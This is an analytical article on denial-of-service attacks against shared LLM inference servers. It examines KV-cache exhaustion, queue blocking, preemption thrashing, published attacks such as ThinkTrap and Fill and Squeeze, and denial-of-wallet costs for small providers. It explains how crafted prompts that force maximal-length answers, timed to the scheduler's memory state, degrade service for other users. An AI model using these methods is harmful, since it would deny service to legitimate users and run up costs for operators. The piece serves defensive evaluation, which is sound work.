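One request of 32,768 tokens adds 4.8 GB of data to read at every step, which slows each step by about 30% on an otherwise quiet server. About 65 ordinary requests would together hold the same number of tokens and add about as much reading, but they would produce 65 tokens per step instead of one.

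Wang and colleagues looked for this effect by timing the individual operations in a decoding step. Under attack, the operations limited by arithmetic took as long as before, but attention, which reads the cache, slowed down. This fits the explanation that requests compete for memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read its memory. Continuous batching cannot prevent this competition because it controls when a request runs, not how much data the processor must read for it.

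The slowdown raises the time per output token for everyone in the running group, but only up to a limit. In the table, each step takes about 2.6 times as long with a completely full cache as with an empty one, which is annoying but leaves the service usable. Wang and colleagues consider the competition for bandwidth too weak on its own to deny anyone service.

An attacker can estimate how full the server's cache is from the interval between tokens, without access to the server's internal data. In the same tests, this interval rose almost in proportion to the amount of cache in use, and any customer can measure it in their own answers.

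### A queue that stops moving

Once the memory is full, the harm no longer has a natural limit. vLLM allocates memory blocks only as a request needs them, without reserving any for tokens that might be generated later. *vLLM V1 Scheduling and Memory Management* explains that this lets many more requests run together, since most stop far short of their limits. It also means that the scheduler admits a short prompt that will lead to a 32,768-token answer as easily as any other short prompt.

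When the request at the front of the waiting queue needs more blocks than are free, the scheduler stops admitting requests for that step. It never removes a running request to make room for a new one, and it doesn't look further down the queue for a smaller one. Suppose there is room for 1,000 more tokens, the first waiting request has a 1,500-token prompt, and the next 20 have 40-token prompts. All 20 would fit, even after rounding up to whole blocks, but they have to wait behind the first.

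Wang and colleagues show that head-of-line blocking persists in another form under continuous batching, although descriptions of the technique often credit it with solving the problem, as the guide to vLLM's scheduler does. Short requests no longer wait for a batch to end, but they can still wait for memory, while the processor may have plenty of computing power to spare.

How long the queue stalls depends on which requests fill the memory. If several hundred ordinary requests fill it and each takes around 10 seconds, one finishes every few hundredths of a second, and the queue hardly pauses. About 11 answers that will each reach 32,768 tokens would fill the same memory if they were at evenly spread stages of generation. At 50 milliseconds per token, each takes 27 minutes, so one finishes only every two and a half minutes. Each finished answer frees enough memory for about 65 ordinary requests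 to start together.

Users in the queue wait a long time for their first token. Users whose answers are already under way may notice little, and the operator again can't detect the delay from the number of tokens per second. A first-come, first-served rule, which most people would consider fair, contributes to the delay because it makes all the smaller requests wait behind the one at the front.

### Removing requests that have already started

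Full memory affects running requests too, because each one needs a new block for every 16 tokens it generates. If no block is free, the scheduler preempts a running request, removing it from the group and reusing its memory. By default, it preempts the request that joined most recently, then the next most recent, until enough memory is free. If the request that needs the block is itself the newest, the scheduler preempts that one. It also admits no requests from the queue during a step that involved a preemption.

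The rule sensibly protects requests that have run for a long time, since they have the most work to lose and pausing them in turn would delay everyone. During an attack, however, it tends to protect the wrong requests, because long answers that started several minutes ago are safe while the newest requests, often short ones from ordinary users, can be paused.

Suppose six long answers start together on the server described above. Each has a short prompt, so the scheduler admits them all, although only five would fit at their full length of 32,768 tokens. They fill the cache when each reaches 30,000 tokens. On a server with no other work, this would take about 17 minutes, as the steps slow from 19 to 50 milliseconds. If other people are using the server, memory runs out sooner, and the scheduler starts to remove their requests. Removing a short request that holds 400 tokens frees 25 blocks.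 The six long answers fill that space in about 67 steps, or just over three seconds, and the scheduler has to remove another request.

Wang and colleagues describe how the removed request goes back to the front of the waiting queue and resumes when there is enough memory. The server can restore it in two ways.

With recomputation, the server discards the request's part of the cache and later recalculates it from the prompt and the answer so far. The server keeps the text already written, so the user sees the answer pause and then continue. Recomputation is the default in the current version of vLLM. It processes many tokens in parallel, as prefill does, so it is much faster than writing the answer was. But it produces nothing new and uses part of the step's token budget. The vLLM documentation notes that prefill work slows the decoding of other requests in the same step, so recomputation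 can delay people whose own requests never left the group.

With swapping, the server copies the keys and values to the computer's main memory and copies them back later. This avoids repeating the calculation but moves a lot of data over a slower connection. For a request with 30,000 tokens, the server would move 4.4 GB in each direction. Gordic notes that only the older version of vLLM supported swapping for preemption. According to the documentation, recomputation has less overhead in the current design.

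The difference between the two has since narrowed. *Tiered KV Cache Offloading in vLLM* (Ozeri, Harnik and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that keeps evicted keys and values in main memory, in storage or on other machines, so that vLLM can reload them instead of recalculating them. This should reduce the work of restoring a request, but it doesn't remove the bottleneck, because the data still needs room on the card before the request can continue.

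Even without this feature, a request that returns quickly may be able to reuse part of its cache, because vLLM leaves the contents of a freed block in place until another request needs the block. This helps least when memory is scarcest, because other requests then take over the freed blocks almost immediately.

### When the server repeats its own work

An occasional preemption briefly pauses one user's request. The greater danger is thrashing, in which the server repeatedly removes and restores the same requests. A restored request becomes the newest in the group again, so it is the first to be removed when memory runs out. A short request can be removed several times before it finishes.

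Restoring a long request can be even more wasteful. Suppose the scheduler has removed all the short requests and now has to remove one of the six long answers. That frees room for 30,000 tokens, but the removed answer returns to the front of the queue and needs that room again. If the server processes at most 2,048 tokens per step, it needs at least 15 steps to recalculate the cache. The other five answers keep growing during those steps, so memory can run out again just before the sixth can resume. Meanwhile, the recalculation uses most of each step's token limit, which could have gone to new prompts.

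Wang and colleagues built an attack on this weakness. It first fills the server's memory with long answers, which blocks the queue, and then adds smaller requests so that the server has to keep preempting running requests. The smaller requests cost the attacker little, but each preemption forces the server to repeat work on someone else's request, which may amount to thousands of steps. In their tests, this delayed other users far more than requesting long answers without regard to the server's state.

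Thrashing can also happen without an attacker, when many ordinary answers grow at the same time or a burst of new requests joins before the earlier ones have finished. A long document can also cause preemption. Its first chunk may fit, but once the request is running, each further chunk can push out smaller requests whose answers were already being generated.

### Reserving memory or taking the risk

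A scheduler could avoid preemption by reserving enough memory for the longest answer each request might produce. On the example server, a limit of 32,768 tokens per request would allow only 5 requests to run together, even if all of them stopped after 500 tokens. A limit of 4,096 would allow 43. With no reservation, the same server can run about 360 ordinary requests, but nothing prevents preemption if several turn out to be long. Reserving more memory therefore means fewer interrupted answers but longer queues.

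SGLang lets the operator choose a point between these extremes through a setting called schedule conservativeness, which controls how cautiously the server admits new requests. According to the documentation, the server can be too cautious when many users ask for a high output limit but their answers stop early. Memory then sits unused while requests wait in the queue. If the setting is too low, the cache fills up and the server has to retract requests, which is SGLang's term for preemption.

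The right setting depends on how long answers usually are, and an attacker can change that without warning. A server tuned for short answers is normally efficient but has the least room to spare when answers become long. Operators can spot this early from the number of preemptions, which both programs report. A few preemptions are normal on a busy machine. According to SGLang's documentation, about one retraction a minute is acceptable, and more cautious admission is recommended only if retractions become frequent.

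## Do over-long answers really degrade a shared service?

Published measurements disagree widely. At the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Li and colleagues presented ThinkTrap, an attack they report can cut a server's throughput to as little as 1% of normal with ten or fewer prompts a minute. In the same month, Wang and colleagues reported that other users waited only 3–5.7% longer even when attackers sent 50–75% of the requests. The two teams used very different servers and did not always measure delays for the same group of users.

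### Where the 1% figure comes from

ThinkTrap searches for short prompts, usually of 20 tokens, that make a model write for as long as possible. Its only feedback is the length of each answer. In June and July 2025, Li and colleagues tried it on eight hosted models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with answers capped at 4,096 tokens. For each model, finding prompts whose answers ran to about the cap took between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens of output and cost less than 50 cents.

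These queries showed how long the answers became, but not what happened to the services. According to the ethics statement, the team sent commercial services only a small number of ordinary queries and ran all its stress tests on private and university machines, three of which appear in the paper. The 1% figure in the abstract was therefore not measured on a commercial platform, though a reader could easily think it was because the abstract mentions commercial services just before it.

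| System | Model | Attack prompts per minute | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 Ascend processors (Huawei's AI accelerators) | Not named | 5 | Delays up to 100 times normal, throughput as low as 1%, in extreme cases complete failure |
| Four RTX 2080 Ti cards with the Transformers library | A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 10 | Growing delays, then full memory after about 80 prompts |
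| Eight Ascend 910B processors with MindIE, Huawei's serving software | A similar model with 70 billion parameters | 10 | Collapse after several tens of prompts, even with a detector for repetitive output |

The 1% figure and the hundredfold delay come from the 16-processor server, which appears only in the introduction. The evaluation does not describe the server's model, software, output cap or ordinary traffic. Li and colleagues repeat both figures in their conference slides for an unnamed "multi-GPU server", adding only that throughput is measured in tokens rather than requests. These details are too few for anyone to check the result or judge which other servers it might apply to.

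The team documents the test on the RTX 2080 Ti cards much better. These are gaming cards from 2018 with 11 GB of memory each. The server received 100 attack prompts, one every six seconds, with a cap of 32,768 tokens. The first answers took about four minutes, and about 40 prompts had arrived by then. Each card used at most 4 GB at the start, but the fullest had reached 8 GB after 80 prompts. The software needed part of the remaining memory for itself, so many requests failed or timed out. The server then kept responding slowly until the next crash.

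### Why a 1,024-token cap barely helped

Li and colleagues repeated this test with lower output caps. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, the server performed almost as badly as without one. A cap of 256 still left it much slower than normal, and only a cap of 128 kept it stable. They conclude that a cap is not a practical defence, because few users would accept answers limited to 128 tokens.

Another possible explanation is that longer answers required more tokens per second than the server could produce. Ten answers a minute require about 21 tokens per second if each has 128 tokens, 43 if each has 256, and 171 if each has 1,024. Suppose the server could produce 30 tokens per second in total. It would keep up at 128 tokens and fall steadily behind at 256. At 1,024, work would arrive almost six times as fast as the server could finish it, so a ten-minute test with that cap would look much the same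 as one with no cap. The figure of 30 is an assumption, and Li and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but it fits the pattern they found.

That speed is also plausible for this set-up. Transformers is a general-purpose library for running and training models, and it doesn't normally combine requests that arrive at different times into one running batch, so the server loses most of the benefit of batching. A server that produced 500 tokens per second in total would have spare capacity at a cap of 1,024. The cap test is good evidence about a slow server without continuous batching, but it doesn't show that moderate caps fail elsewhere.

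### Whose delay did the tests measure?

Li and colleagues describe no ordinary traffic on the RTX 2080 Ti server, so the delays they measured there appear to be those of the attack prompts. The time to first token is still a fair guide to the delay for ordinary users, since an ordinary request that arrived at the same moment would probably have waited about as long. The total time to an answer is a much poorer guide, because an attack request takes a long time even on an empty server.

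The same problem affects the best-known figure for AutoDoS, an attack that splits a question into many sub-questions. *Crabs* (Zhang et al., Findings of ACL 2025) introduced the attack and reported that it made all 11 models in the study reach their output limit. GPT-4o, for example, wrote 16,384 tokens, which took more than five minutes.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the AutoDoS attack on a server with two 24 GB RTX 4090 cards. They report that it worsened performance by a factor of up to 250 for Ministral, the worst-affected of four models, just over 100 for Qwen and Llama, and about 20 for Gemma. According to its caption, however, the table behind these figures compares the latency of AutoDoS queries with that of benign queries. The 250-fold increase may therefore describe how long the attacker waited for a very long answer, in which case it is little evidence that other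 users were affected.

The table's throughput figures add no information to its latency figures, because each throughput is 1 divided by the latency, apart from rounding. The units are also unclear, though this doesn't affect the ratios. Zhang and colleagues give throughput in requests per minute, which would put the latencies in minutes and make them far too long for the access times they report in the same paragraph.

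Those access times are closer to what users would experience. The total time for a request rose from 15.4 to 277.2 seconds, and the share spent waiting rose from 12% to 42.4%, so the wait grew from about 2 to 118 seconds. The rest of the time grew from about 14 to 160 seconds. Either sharing the server slowed every answer almost twelvefold, or the average includes the attack's own answers.

AutoDoS also crashed the server with 8 parallel requests, while 64 parallel ordinary requests used only 45% of the memory. Like the RTX 2080 Ti cards, this server used more memory as requests arrived, until it failed. vLLM instead makes requests wait or preempts them, so the same attack might only cause long queues there, although a user whose request times out in the queue would still get no answer.

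### Little delay while memory is free

Wang and colleagues measured how much an attack delayed ordinary users. They ran Qwen3-8B under vLLM on one L40S card, let 16 requests run at once, and attacked the server with LoopLLM, which keeps a model repeating itself. When 50–75% of requests were malicious, other users' time to first token rose by 3–5.7%, and their time per output token rose by about 5 milliseconds, or roughly 7%.

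The effect is small in both versions of the paper, but Wang and colleagues report it inconsistently. In one version, the 3–5.7% refers to latency in general, and they say the total rose from 7 to 8 seconds. That would be a 14% increase, though rounding could explain the difference, since a rise from 7.4 to 7.8 seconds is 5.4%. The other version applies the percentage to time to first token and omits the figures in seconds.

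They also derive a limit on how much one attack request can add to another user's average time to first token:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{TTFT}_{\text{attack}}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{TTFT}_{\text{benign}}] \le \frac{T_{\text{prefill}}}{B}$$

Here TTFT is time to first token, *T*_prefill is the time the server needs to read the attacker's prompt, and *B* is the number of requests that can run together. If *T*_prefill is 0.4 seconds and *B* is 16, the average added wait is at most 25 milliseconds. The length of the attacker's answer is not in the formula because, under continuous batching, the answer occupies only one of the 16 places.

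The limit holds only if memory is free and the server is using less than 1 − 1/*B* of its capacity, or about 94% with 16 places. It also applies to only one attack request. If long answers hold 12 of the 16 places, ordinary users share the other four. That may be enough on a quiet server, but a queue will form if ordinary requests arrive faster than four places can handle.

The test was also unlikely to run out of memory. By the earlier estimate, this card's cache holds about 180,000 tokens, so 16 requests would have to average more than 11,000 tokens each to fill it. In separate measurements, Wang and colleagues found that 16 simultaneous requests never used more than about 9% of the cache. The small delays therefore apply to cases where long answers occupy places in the running group but leave most of the memory free.

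### The same software under sustained load

The main experiments in the same paper lead to a different conclusion. Wang and colleagues again used vLLM on a single L40S card. Ordinary requests came from Alpaca, a collection of short instructions, and arrived at random intervals, while the attackers sent their prompts throughout the test. The table gives the mean time to first token, with the number of preemptions in brackets.

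| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 s (0) | 0.13 s (0) | 0.08 s (0) |
| Engorgio | 0.12 s (0) | 0.13 s (0) | 0.10 s (0) |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 s (1,104) | 3.46 s (3,414) | 1.07 s (89) |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 s (538) | 10.55 s (3,179) | 13.29 s (773) |
| Fill and Squeeze with plain-text prompts | 11.05 s (618) | 97.83 s (1,367) | 5.31 s (1,098) |
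| Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack | 35.95 s (524) | 104.50 s (1,380) | 16.08 s (506) |

LoopLLM on Qwen3-8B is the most useful comparison, because the test with 16 places used the same attack, model, software and type of card. The delay grew by a few per cent in that test, but here the mean wait was 12 times as long, and P99 rose from 0.27 to 58 seconds. On Gemma3-12B, P99 rose from 0.21 seconds to 37 under LoopLLM and 53 under ExtendAttack. Wang and colleagues describe existing attacks as "largely ineffective" against modern serving systems, but their own results support that only for Engorgio.

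The preemptions suggest that memory is the reason waits grew. Waits hardly changed in the cases without preemptions and rose in every case with them. But the number of preemptions doesn't predict the length of the wait. LoopLLM caused the most preemptions on Gemma3-12B, but much shorter waits than Fill and Squeeze. The count doesn't measure how much work the server repeats after each preemption or how long requests are blocked in the queue.

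An average can hide very uneven delays. On the DeepSeek model, LoopLLM raised the mean wait to 1.07 seconds, but the 99th percentile (P99) was only 0.56 seconds. A mean can exceed P99 only if the slowest 1% of requests are extremely slow. Those requests probably waited well over a minute on average, while the other 99% waited no more than 0.56 seconds.

Engorgio probably failed because it no longer made the models write long answers. Wang and colleagues give example prices of $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. If they used these prices for their cost totals, the average answer to an Engorgio prompt on Qwen3-8B had at most about 170 tokens, compared with up to 1,800 for LoopLLM. Engorgio also had weak results on newer models in the Chatter Attack study. We can therefore learn little from its failure here about how well vLLM copes with long answers.

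### Filling the memory on purpose

Wang and colleagues' own attack, Fill and Squeeze, adapts to the server's state to cause repeated preemptions. On Qwen3-8B, it raised the mean time to first token from 0.15 seconds to 11 seconds with plain-text prompts and 36 seconds with ExtendAttack prompts. The 99th percentile was about 400 seconds in both cases. Answers that had already started also slowed down, with the time per output token rising from 35 milliseconds to between 180 and 195 milliseconds.

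Fill and Squeeze also cost less than the older attacks in most of these tests. On Qwen3-8B, combining it with ExtendAttack took 73 requests and $0.42, while LoopLLM took 295 requests and $0.80. But it wasn't always more harmful. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack alone caused longer waits than Fill and Squeeze with plain-text prompts. In a separate test of reasoning tasks on Qwen3-8B, ExtendAttack alone raised the mean wait to 20 seconds, compared with 28 for the two combined. An attacker who knows nothing about the server's state can therefore do much of the same damage if the answers are long enough.

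The delays also depend on what other users send. Wang and colleagues replaced these users' short Alpaca instructions with longer conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats. On Qwen3-8B, the mean wait under Fill and Squeeze fell from 11 seconds to 2.6, while the time per output token rose from 194 to 254 milliseconds. On the DeepSeek model, the mean wait was about the same with either kind of traffic.

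When Wang and colleagues imitated real traffic patterns, the average delays were far smaller. They used BurstGPT, a record of about 10 million real requests, to recreate quiet and busy hours, with between 14 and 115 conversations in each. Half of the requests were malicious. The mean time to first token was 136 milliseconds in the quiet hour and 210 in the busiest. Few users would notice a wait of a fifth of a second, although Wang and colleagues stress the 54% increase. Even the busiest hour had fewer than two conversations a minute, so this result mainly shows that the attack adds little delay on average when the server has few users.

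The delays also depend on the share of traffic that is malicious. With the total request rate held constant, delays from Fill and Squeeze rose sharply once half of all requests were malicious, while those from older attacks rose more gradually. An attacker can easily supply half the traffic on a server with a handful of users, but doing so is much harder on a popular one.

### Computing speed or memory?

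An attack can overload a server in two ways. It can demand more tokens per second than the server can produce, or it can fill the cache. The output cap affects both, but not equally. Suppose attack requests arrive at a rate of λ per second, every answer runs to the cap of *L* tokens, and the server writes each answer at *g* tokens per second. The attack then demands λ*L* tokens per second. Each answer takes *L*/*g* seconds, so λ*L*/*g* of them are running at any time. They hold *L*/2 tokens each on average, so the total number of tokens in the cache is

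$$M = \frac{\lambda L^2}{2g}$$

Doubling the cap doubles the computation needed but quadruples the memory. The table applies this to ten attack prompts a minute, with each answer generated at 25 tokens per second, and compares the memory needed with the 180,000-token cache on Wang and colleagues' card.

| Output cap | Tokens demanded per second | Average tokens in the cache | Share of the cache |
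|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 21 | 55 | 0.03% |
| 256 | 43 | 220 | 0.1% |
| 1,024 | 171 | 3,500 | 2% |
| 4,096 | 683 | 56,000 | 31% |
| 8,192 | 1,365 | 224,000 | 124% |
| 32,768 | 5,461 | 3,580,000 | About 20 times its size |

On these assumptions, a server that produces 30 tokens per second becomes too slow to keep up when the cap on output is between 128 and 256 tokens. A server with continuous batching easily handles a cap of 1,024 and runs out of memory between 4,096 and 8,192. The estimate leaves out prompts, ordinary requests and the slowdown as the cache fills, so the real limit would be lower. But it shows how the same attack at the same rate can overload one server and hardly affect another.

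Wang and colleagues tested the Fill and Squeeze attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a cap of 8,192 tokens for the prompt and answer together. The mean time to first token was 127 milliseconds, slightly below the 144 without an attack, but the time per output token rose from 32 to 54 milliseconds. They attribute this result partly to the cap and partly to the model's habit of ending its answers early, so the test doesn't isolate the cap's effect. They treat the cap as a property of the model, but Zhang and colleagues ran the same model with a context of 128,000 tokens, so an operator could choose the lower limit for many other models too.

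The role of the serving software is harder to establish because none of the three teams ran the same attack on the same hardware with different serving programs. The contrast between Transformers and vLLM fits what is known about batching, but the two servers also differed in their cards, models and traffic. Ten attack prompts a minute brought down a service running MindIE, a dedicated serving program, on data-centre hardware with 512 GB of memory in total, so dedicated serving software does not always prevent a collapse.

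### Adding cards and users

In the clearest test of free memory, Wang and colleagues kept the strength of Fill and Squeeze constant and spread the model over more cards. The server stores only one copy of the weights, so cache space grows faster than the number of cards. By the same calculation as before, Qwen3-8B would have room for about 475,000 tokens on two L40S cards, 1.1 million on four and 2.2 million on eight, which is about 12 times as many as on one.

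Going from two cards to four greatly reduced other users' delays. The attacker could no longer trigger repeated preemption and had to keep sending expensive long requests. With eight cards, the attack did little harm unless more than about 80 ordinary users were active at once and took up the spare memory.

The load therefore matters as much as the hardware. A server with plenty of memory may withstand an attack at night but fail at midday. Attacks are also cheaper during busy periods. In the test with real traffic patterns, the attacker's costs fell from $3.38 in the quiet hour to $2.17 in the busiest, because ordinary requests had already filled part of the cache. Operators could keep more memory in reserve, but Wang and colleagues note that this conflicts with the commercial need to keep expensive cards busy.

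### Large commercial fleets

None of these experiments stressed a commercial platform, since doing so could have harmed real customers. The largest server tested had 16 processors. A large provider runs many copies of a model and distributes requests among them, so an attacker can't easily concentrate on one copy.

Suppose a provider divided ten attack prompts a minute evenly among 100 copies of the model, each with the same 180,000-token cache. With a cap of 32,768 tokens, the attack would take up about 20% of each copy's memory. That is a surprisingly large share for such a low request rate, but it would not stop the service unless the copies were already nearly full. The attacker would also have to buy almost 20 million output tokens an hour, which would cost about $30 at Wang and colleagues' example price, or about $300 at $15 per million. Blocking all 100 copies would take several times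 as many requests, probably from many accounts.

A real fleet could do better or worse than this calculation suggests. The provider may add capacity when queues grow, limit how many requests an account can run at once, or send long requests to separate machines. But it may also run its machines close to capacity, and a routing system that sends similar requests to the same copy of the model could unintentionally concentrate an attack there. Laboratory tests can't settle how a real fleet would do, because that depends on how the particular company manages it.

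Attack prompts from the laboratory don't necessarily work on commercial models. When Li and colleagues sent ThinkTrap prompts made for the small Llama model to other Llama models, the answers stayed below 800 tokens, as did most answers from four unrelated models. The prompts worked much better on models trained on the same DeepSeek-R1 data, where answers often exceeded 4,096 tokens. An attacker would therefore need a separate search for most commercial models, but by the team's figures, that costs less than a dollar.

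### Few independent checks

Independent replications of the main results are hard to find. Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing language-model applications, lists both attacks in its vulnerability catalogue. The entries for ThinkTrap (*LLM Infinite Thinking DoS*) and Fill and Squeeze (*Fill-Squeeze Scheduler DoS*) each give only the original paper as evidence and report no independent reproduction. A vendor's catalogue is only weak evidence that nobody has repeated the experiments.

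Wang and colleagues' tests of Engorgio, LoopLLM and ExtendAttack come closest to an independent check, since other teams developed those attacks. The results for Engorgio also show that the setting matters a lot, because it considerably delayed other users on its developers' rented server but barely increased waiting times when Wang and colleagues tested it on newer models under vLLM.

The other experiments should be easier to repeat for some attacks than for others. Wang and colleagues have published their code, as have Zhang and colleagues, but Li and colleagues withheld the attack configurations to prevent abuse. Wang and colleagues left ThinkTrap and AutoDoS out of their comparison, so their results don't show how much either attack would delay ordinary users under vLLM.

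## Why are small providers more exposed, and what has happened in practice?

A provider's customers demand a certain number of tokens per second, which is the number of requests per second multiplied by the mean length of the answers. Ten requests a minute that each run to 32,768 tokens, the heaviest case in the earlier estimate, demand

$$\frac{10}{60} \times 32{,}768 \approx 5{,}461 \text{ tokens per second}$$

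Ten requests a minute that each produce a 32,768-token answer require about 5,461 tokens per second, compared with about 33 for ordinary 200-token answers. A large provider would hardly notice the extra load, but a host running a large model on a single H100, an NVIDIA data-centre card, could not generate tokens that fast.

### One card, eight cards and a fleet

The fairest comparison keeps the model the same. gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, can run on a single data-centre card. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues, 2026) reports the model's highest measured throughput on NVIDIA hardware, once with prompts and answers of about 4,000 tokens each and once with 64,000 of each. The cloud company Nebius reports its results on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell Ultra cards, from a March 2026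 industry benchmark, in *MLPerf® Inference v6.0*.

| System running gpt-oss-120B | Tokens per second | Share needed for the ten long answers |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 card, short texts | 1,400 | 390% |
| One H100 card, long texts | 300 | About 1,800% |
| Eight H100 cards, short texts | 29,600 | 18% |
| Eight H100 cards, long texts | 5,700 | 96% |
| Eight B200 cards, short texts | 63,900 | 9% |
| Eight B200 cards, long texts | 15,200 | 36% |
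| One Blackwell Ultra card, benchmark mix | 14,973 | 36% |
| 72 Blackwell Ultra cards, benchmark mix | 1,096,770 | 0.5% |

In the example, prompts are short and a running request holds about 16,000 tokens on average, so the real capacity should lie between the figures for short and long texts.

A server with one H100 card is at a greater disadvantage than the number of cards suggests, because eight cards produce about 20 times as much output as one. A single H100 has to hold the whole model, which leaves little memory for the KV cache, so few requests can share each reading of the weights. In the long test, Bercovich and colleagues found that one H100 often had room for only one request at a time. But one Blackwell Ultra card would be fast enough for the ten long answers at its benchmark speed, so a small host's exposure also depends on how new its hardware is.

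Two other tests of a single card also fell short of the 5,461 output tokens per second that the ten long answers need. Signal65's *AI On-Premises* (2025) reports about half that rate, 2,668 output tokens per second, across 128 simultaneous requests (21 per request), with answers of only 128 tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100* reports 8,973 tokens per second, but this counts input as well as output. Each request had about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, so the card generated only around 1,000 tokens per second. An operator who mistook the combined figure for output speed would overestimate the server's capacity about ninefold.

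Larger models leave even less spare capacity. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) lists 886 tokens per second for DeepSeek-R1 on H100 hardware and 2,140 for Llama 3.1 405B, with prompts and answers of equal length in both tests. Better software can raise throughput quickly. According to NVIDIA, DeepSeek-R1's throughput on the same type of hardware rose from 2,907 to 8,064 tokens per second per card in six months. Large operators have specialists for this tuning, while a small host may still run last year's configuration.

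A provider's capacity also depends on how fast it has to generate each customer's answer. In one example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the output of each card from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. A small provider that attracts customers with fast answers therefore has much less capacity to absorb an attack than it would have with the same hardware at slower speeds.

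### Spare capacity and recovery

Ordinary customers already use part of a server's capacity. If they demand *D* tokens per second, the attack adds *A* and the server can produce *C*, a backlog grows whenever *D* + *A* exceeds *C*. After an attack of *t* seconds, the time needed to clear the backlog is

$$\frac{(D + A - C)\,t}{C - D}$$

Suppose a one-card host can produce 1,400 tokens per second and is already using half that capacity when an attacker sends ten long requests a minute for ten minutes. The backlog reaches almost 2.9 million tokens. Once the attack stops, the host has 700 tokens per second to spare, so it needs another 68 minutes to catch up.

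Eight H100 cards at half load would build up no backlog if they reached the 29,600 tokens per second measured with short texts. At 85% load they would fall slightly behind but recover in just over two minutes. The calculation leaves out memory limits, which can block the queue sooner, as the earlier tests on gaming cards showed. It also assumes that the server finishes every answer, and recovery would be faster if it cancelled the answers of users who had disconnected.

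Small providers also often have less spare capacity relative to what they need. A company with thousands of customers can predict its total load fairly well because individual peaks tend to average out. A host with 20 customers has to leave a larger share of its hardware idle, earning nothing, to be equally safe from overload.

### Separating customers and adding machines

A provider can contain the damage by limiting each customer to a fixed share of the hardware. If no customer may use more than a tenth of the eight H100 cards, an attacker gets at most 2,960 tokens per second and has to wait for the rest. The limit has to cover cache memory as well as speed, or a few long answers could still fill the cache.

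A tenth of a single H100's throughput is only 140 tokens per second, enough for five simultaneous answers at 25 tokens per second each. A legitimate business customer may need more than that, so the owner of a small server has a strong reason to let customers share the card without individual limits. However, this allows one customer to crowd out the others.

Large providers can also move machines to where they need them. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's figures for 24 hours in late February 2025. DeepSeek used an average of 227 eight-card servers, with a peak of 278, and moved some of them to research and training at night. The service generated 168 billion tokens in that period, or about 1.9 million per second. Each server produced around 14,800 tokens per second when generating answers, so the ten long requests a minute would have needed about 37% of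 one server.

A host with one card has no other machines to reassign, but it can rent more. SemiAnalysis puts the rental price of an H100 at $1.17 to $1.78 an hour. At 1,400 tokens per second per card, four extra cards would handle the attack for about $5 to $7 an hour. At the 300 tokens per second measured with long texts, it would take 19 cards and cost $22 to $34 an hour. The queue also keeps growing while the new machines start and load the model. If the host lets the system add cards without a limit, the attacker can no longer stop the service so easily but can run up the rental bill.

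### When the provider pays by the token

Many small providers own no GPUs. They build their application on a larger company's model and pay for every token. The larger company can usually produce 5,461 extra tokens per second without difficulty, so the small provider runs out of money or quota while its supplier's hardware keeps working.

OWASP describes denial of wallet as an attack that exploits this pay-per-use pricing. The calculation below uses the GPT-5.4 price given earlier, $15 per million output tokens, and excludes input costs. Newer models may cost more or less, and the bill changes in proportion.

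| | All ordinary customers | One abusive customer |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 10,000 | 14,400 |
| Output tokens per request | 500 | 32,768 |
| Output tokens per day | 5 million | 472 million |
| Cost per day | $75 | $7,078 |

The abusive customer sends 1.4 times as many requests as all other customers combined but costs 94 times as much. If the attack starts on a Friday evening and nobody notices for 60 hours, it adds about $17,700 to the bill.

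A reseller that charges by the token passes the cost of long answers on to the attacker, who would need a stolen account or payment card to avoid it. With a flat subscription, the reseller bears the loss. A $20 monthly fee covers about 40 answers of 32,768 tokens. An attacker sending ten requests a minute would use that up in four minutes.

Over-long outputs lengthen the queue for a host that runs its own hardware, but they don't raise its bill, because one rented H100 costs $28 to $43 a day however many tokens it produces. A reseller's service, by contrast, may work perfectly until the money runs out or the supplier suspends the account.

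Traffic that could bankrupt a small reseller may look ordinary to its supplier. The attack in the table would produce about 14 billion tokens in a month. According to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), one person at OpenAI uses about 100 billion tokens a month, and the company's chief executive knows of an even heavier user elsewhere. OpenAI (2025) reported that its developer platform handled 6 billion tokens per minute, about 18,000 times the attack's rate. These totals may include input tokens, so the comparisons are approximate.

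### One limit for all customers

A supplier may also limit how many tokens an account can use per minute. If a reseller sends all its customers' requests through one account, the customers share that limit.

Suppose the limit is 400,000 output tokens per minute. Ordinary customers send 300 requests a minute with 500-token answers, which uses 150,000 tokens. An attacker then adds ten requests for 32,768 tokens each, or 327,680 in total. If the supplier admits those ten first, only 72,320 tokens are left, enough for 144 of the 300 ordinary requests. The other 156 fail or have to be retried later. Automatic retries can make things worse if the supplier counts failed attempts towards a request limit.

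If the supplier deducts the maximum length a request asks for, rather than the length of the finished answer, an attacker doesn't need a prompt that keeps the model writing. Ten requests with the maximum set to 32,768 tokens would use up the same quota even if every answer stopped after a sentence. A badly configured application could also exhaust its own quota by asking for the maximum every time.

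The limit works as the supplier intends, because it protects the supplier's other customers from the reseller's traffic. All the harm falls on people who use the reseller's application, which may be unusable while the supplier's status page shows no problem. To fix this, the reseller needs a higher quota, or separate limits for its own customers that count tokens as well as requests. Adding machines does not help.

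### Free accounts

A free tier removes the cost that might deter an attacker. Many free tiers would be safe if every answer were short. But under a message limit, a 200-token answer and a 32,768-token answer each count as one message, although the second is about 164 times as long.

If a hypothetical free tier allowed 20 messages a day, an attacker would need 30 accounts to send ten long requests a minute for an hour. A reseller that pays $15 per million tokens would owe about $295 for that hour and earn nothing from it. A host with one GPU would pay no more than usual, but its paying customers would wait in the same queue as the attacker's requests unless free users had separate capacity.

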